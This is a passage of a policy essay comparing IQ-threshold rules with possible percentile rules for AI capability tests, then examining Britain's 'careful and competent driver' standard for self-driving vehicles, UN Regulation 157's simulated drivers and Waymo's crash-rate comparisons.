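Someone drafting a percentile rule for AI could start with the error band. The Court's approach in Hall's case creates three outcomes instead of two. A score clearly above or below the line can settle the matter, while a score near it leads to further inquiry. The drafter should state the band's width and confidence level, because Alito could not tell from the majority's opinion which confidence level it meant. The drafter should also specify what happens during the inquiry. For an AI system, safeguards could apply until the inquiry ends.

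The norms need a date and a plan for replacing them. The courts' experience suggests that testing a new sample of people is better than subtracting a fixed number of points a year, since the rate of change may not stay constant. The drafter must also decide whether a new sample changes the threshold for systems already in use.

The drafter should set a rule for conflicting tests before anyone sees the results. This matters more for AI than for defendants, because a developer can run hundreds of tests, and the result under a rule based on the highest or lowest score would then depend mostly on how many it ran. A composite score avoids that problem, but the drafter would need to know how strongly the tests correlate.

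The second kind of evidence could come from trials in which people use the system for real work, or from records of what it has done outside tests. In death-penalty law, the defendant needs both a low score and poor everyday functioning. A safety rule might instead apply when either kind of evidence shows a dangerous ability, because relying on only one kind can miss it.

The parallel with AI is limited because IQ norms come from testing people. A judge can infer something about Smith from an IQ near 70 because people with such scores often struggle with the same parts of life. As with GPT-4's bar exam percentile, the same score need not mean the same thing for a model. The error bands also come from testing people, so they do not show how much a language model's score would vary. Smith's five scores stayed within six points of each other over 35 years, whereas a developer can replace a model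 within months. A court that doubts a person's IQ score can also ask how the person manages at home and at work, and it knows from other people what to expect, but nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that get the same score.

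## The careful and competent driver in self-driving law

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, companies will need government authorisation for vehicles that drive themselves with nobody watching the road. The standard for these vehicles is a hypothetical "careful and competent" driver, whereas an IQ cut-off ranks a defendant against a sample of real people.

### The wording and its status in 2026

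Section 2 of the Act requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles reach a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent ...", and that their use makes British roads safer overall. Robotaxis that were as safe per mile as careful and competent drivers could still fail the second aim if they increased injuries by drawing passengers off buses and adding traffic.

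The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) put a draft of ten principles out for consultation in June. The draft set the minimum standard as "equivalent to" rather than "higher than". The consultation closed on 9 September, and CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), expects the full system to be running in the second half of 2027.

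### Why not the average driver

Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had suggested three possible standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The people they consulted agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else.

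The department argues against using the average driver as the standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If nine drivers in ten crash once per million miles and the tenth crashes 11 times, the average is two crashes per million miles. A vehicle that crashed 1.5 times per million miles would be 25% safer than average but still more dangerous than 90% of drivers.

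The department also considered suggestions that vehicles should perform like "the safest y% of human drivers" or have a fixed percentage fewer collisions. It rejected numerical targets because early British fleets will be too small to provide statistically significant results, police collision records are patchy in some areas, and nobody knows a vehicle's crash rate when deciding whether to authorise it.

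American figures show how serious the first problem is. In the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it was safer, a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash. Twenty trial cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take about 14 years to cover that distance.

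Another problem with using a percentile of drivers, which the department doesn't mention, is that individual drivers crash too rarely for their records to show who belongs to the safest tenth. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year has one about every 26 years, and about 96% of such drivers have none in any single year.

The draft therefore describes behaviour instead, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic laws and adapting to the weather. Britain's driving-test agency has helped adapt the framework its examiners use to assess learner drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific standard, which would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

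### A driver made of reaction times

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) quantifies a similar phrase. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. These systems must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex offers two simulations of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable. They apply when another car cuts in, or when the car in front brakes hard or leaves the lane and exposes a vehicle ahead of it.

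The first simulated driver can only brake. When another car cuts in, the driver starts judging the risk once that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. This takes 0.4 seconds, and the driver needs another 0.75 seconds to start slowing down. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

Suppose the driver is travelling at 90 km/h and the other car cuts in at a steady 54 km/h. The gap between them closes at 10 metres per second until the driver brakes.

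| Stage | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s | 4.0 m |
| Delay before slowing | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |
| Total | 2.8 s | About 21 m |

If the gap was more than 21 metres when timing began, the simulated driver avoids the crash, so a system that hits the other car has failed to prevent a preventable collision. A person who reacted one second later because they were looking at a phone would need 31 metres. A computer that began braking after 0.2 seconds would need only 11.5 metres. According to the annex, machines may prevent some crashes that people cannot.

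For cut-ins, the main text of the regulation also contains a binding formula. The system must avoid the collision if

time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 is a braking rate and 0.35 is a delay in seconds. In the example, this gives 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The regulation measures this gap later, when the other car's tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, and applies the formula only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If the tyre reaches that point 0.72 seconds after the simulated driver's clock starts, a gap of 21 metres has shrunk to 13.8. At gaps between 11.8 and 13.8 metres, the system must therefore avoid a crash that the simulated driver would have had.

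The second simulated driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. Neither simulation is an established description of good human driving. Researchers applied both to 38 real near-crashes and found that the simulated drivers behaved rather differently from the people involved, and that one generally braked later.

Waymo has compared its system's ability to avoid collisions with that of NIEON, its own imaginary driver, who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the danger. The Department for Transport writes that such a driver may, under some definitions, resemble a careful and competent one. However, NIEON has no crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and fully attentive, so evidence from real roads has to use ordinary drivers as the comparison.

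### Crash rates on real roads

Waymo's most recent peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmark on all three main outcomes: any injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or death. The largest total reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate was 96% lower for crashes that caused an injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% lower for crashes that set off an airbag (76% to 98%).

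Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The counts and intervals below follow from its published reductions if we treat the human rates as exact and crashes as independent.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
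| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

These intervals cover only luck. They would not reveal a badly chosen human benchmark, which could shift every result in the table.

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, used a different method and found a smaller reduction. The study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. Its rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

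### What belongs in the human baseline

Self-driving companies in the United States have had to report even minor scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for any-injury crashes by assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in those crashes would be 74%. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are on those measures.

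IIHS instead removed the Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported. It applied this test to 736 crashes involving several companies and kept 22% of them. The result for Waymo depends on 64 driverless crashes. If IIHS had judged 50% more to be reportable, the reduction would have been 52% instead of 68%. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may also explain the weak result in San Francisco.

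Location can affect crash rates as much as the driver does. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so a driver with four per million miles would be safer than average in San Francisco and about twice as dangerous as average in Phoenix. Waymo therefore gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also excludes freeways from the human figures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study period, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. The study therefore doesn't show how safe Waymo's cars would be on freeways. The newspaper adds that self-driving cars often travel empty, which lowers their injury rate because fewer people are there to get hurt.

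The age of the human-driven cars matters less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving the latest generation of cars. For property damage, the reductions were 88% and 86%.

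The hardest question about the baseline is whether to include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo includes them to measure how its cars change safety on today's roads. This is close to the Act's second aim, but the first aim requires a comparison with careful drivers alone. If careful drivers cover 90% of all miles, they would have to account for only 16% of human injury crashes to match Waymo's injury crash rate. That seems unlikely, so Waymo would probably pass this test too, but by a smaller margin than 82%.

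The crash rates from Waymo and IIHS don't account for who was at fault, whereas the insurance comparison counts liability claims, which depend on fault. Rear-end collisions make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of the human benchmark. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains, a type of crash that falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share of what is left. Waymo has almost eliminated some other types, which accounts for part of the difference. Streetsblog USA reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, so in most of Waymo's rear-end collisions the other vehicle probably hit the Waymo, which a careful driver can do little to prevent. A regulator should still count these crashes, in case the cars brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them.

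### Why the comparison is workable

Driving is a single task, so a regulator doesn't have to decide how much a weak memory should count against strong mathematics. The regulator can also measure different kinds of failure in the same unit, injuries per mile. Measurement invariance matters less here because an injury is the harm itself, whereas a high score on a virology test is only indirect evidence of what people could do with a model's help.

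A vehicle could still reduce total injuries while hitting more cyclists, so under the British draft, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" for any group of road users. Partly for this reason, Waymo publishes separate figures for different road users, reporting 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists.

Designing the reference person also avoids the sampling problem. Nobody needs to recruit 299 careful drivers to find the 99th percentile, and anyone who thinks 0.75 seconds is too slow can propose another number. OpenAI's safety framework also describes a reference person, a "mid-career research engineer", but without such numbers. A designed driver stays the same as real drivers get better or worse, although regulators may want to update the model as technology improves.

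Comparison with a simulated driver can help a regulator decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road, and crash rates can show later whether that decision was right. Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, which American companies don't have to report, although they do have to report crashes. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Using crash rates also depends on being able to learn from accidents. Regulators can let a fleet drive millions of miles and count the few serious crashes, but they could not test an AI model's biological risk by waiting for pandemics to occur.

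### Too vague, or too low

In 2025 the Department for Transport asked for evidence on the "careful and competent" standard and received 80 responses, 65 from organizations and 15 from individuals. Its summary, also titled *Automated vehicles*, reports that some respondents considered the phrase too subjective to use and pointed out that British courts have never set an absolute standard for careless driving either. Members of the public who discussed the phrase in six workshops also found it somewhat ambiguous.

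The department answers with its list of behaviours that examiners can observe. This helps, but a principle such as "behave in a predictable manner" still leaves a lot to the examiner's judgement. The UN's simulated driver is far more precise, but the annex describes only three kinds of motorway situation. It gives no reaction time for a child who might step out from behind a parked van, or for a cyclist who wobbles. For city streets, the critics seem to be right that the standard still depends largely on judgement.

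Observed behaviour may also predict less about a machine than about a person. Someone who handles an unfamiliar junction well during a driving test can usually handle similar ones. Respondents warned that self-driving vehicles may vary less than people do and be consistently wrong in certain situations. If every car in a fleet runs the same software, one flaw in it could cause the same kind of crash in hundreds of places.

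Other respondents thought the standard too low. They argued that matching human drivers would mean accepting today's deaths and injuries, even though machines don't get tired and can have better sensors. They also expected the public to forgive a machine less readily than a person. Some suggested requiring vehicles to be ten times safer than human drivers.

The department replied that a careful and competent driver is already better than average, that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would delay vehicles that could save lives. It also wants to match a wider UN regulation on automated driving, which uses almost the same phrase and should take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it. One respondent worried that very cautious vehicles would provoke other drivers to drive aggressively.

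I find the claim about definitions weak, at least for motorways. A drafter could cut the simulated driver's delay from 0.75 seconds to 0.2, which would reduce the gap needed in the cut-in example from 21 metres to 15.5. The argument that a stricter standard would delay deployment is stronger, but how strong depends on the company. If Waymo's American results carried over to Britain, a stricter standard would probably delay it very little. The same standard might keep out competitors whose vehicles are safer than the average driver but not yet as safe as Waymo's. Most competitors don't publish their mileage, so nobody outside those companies knows how many are in that position.
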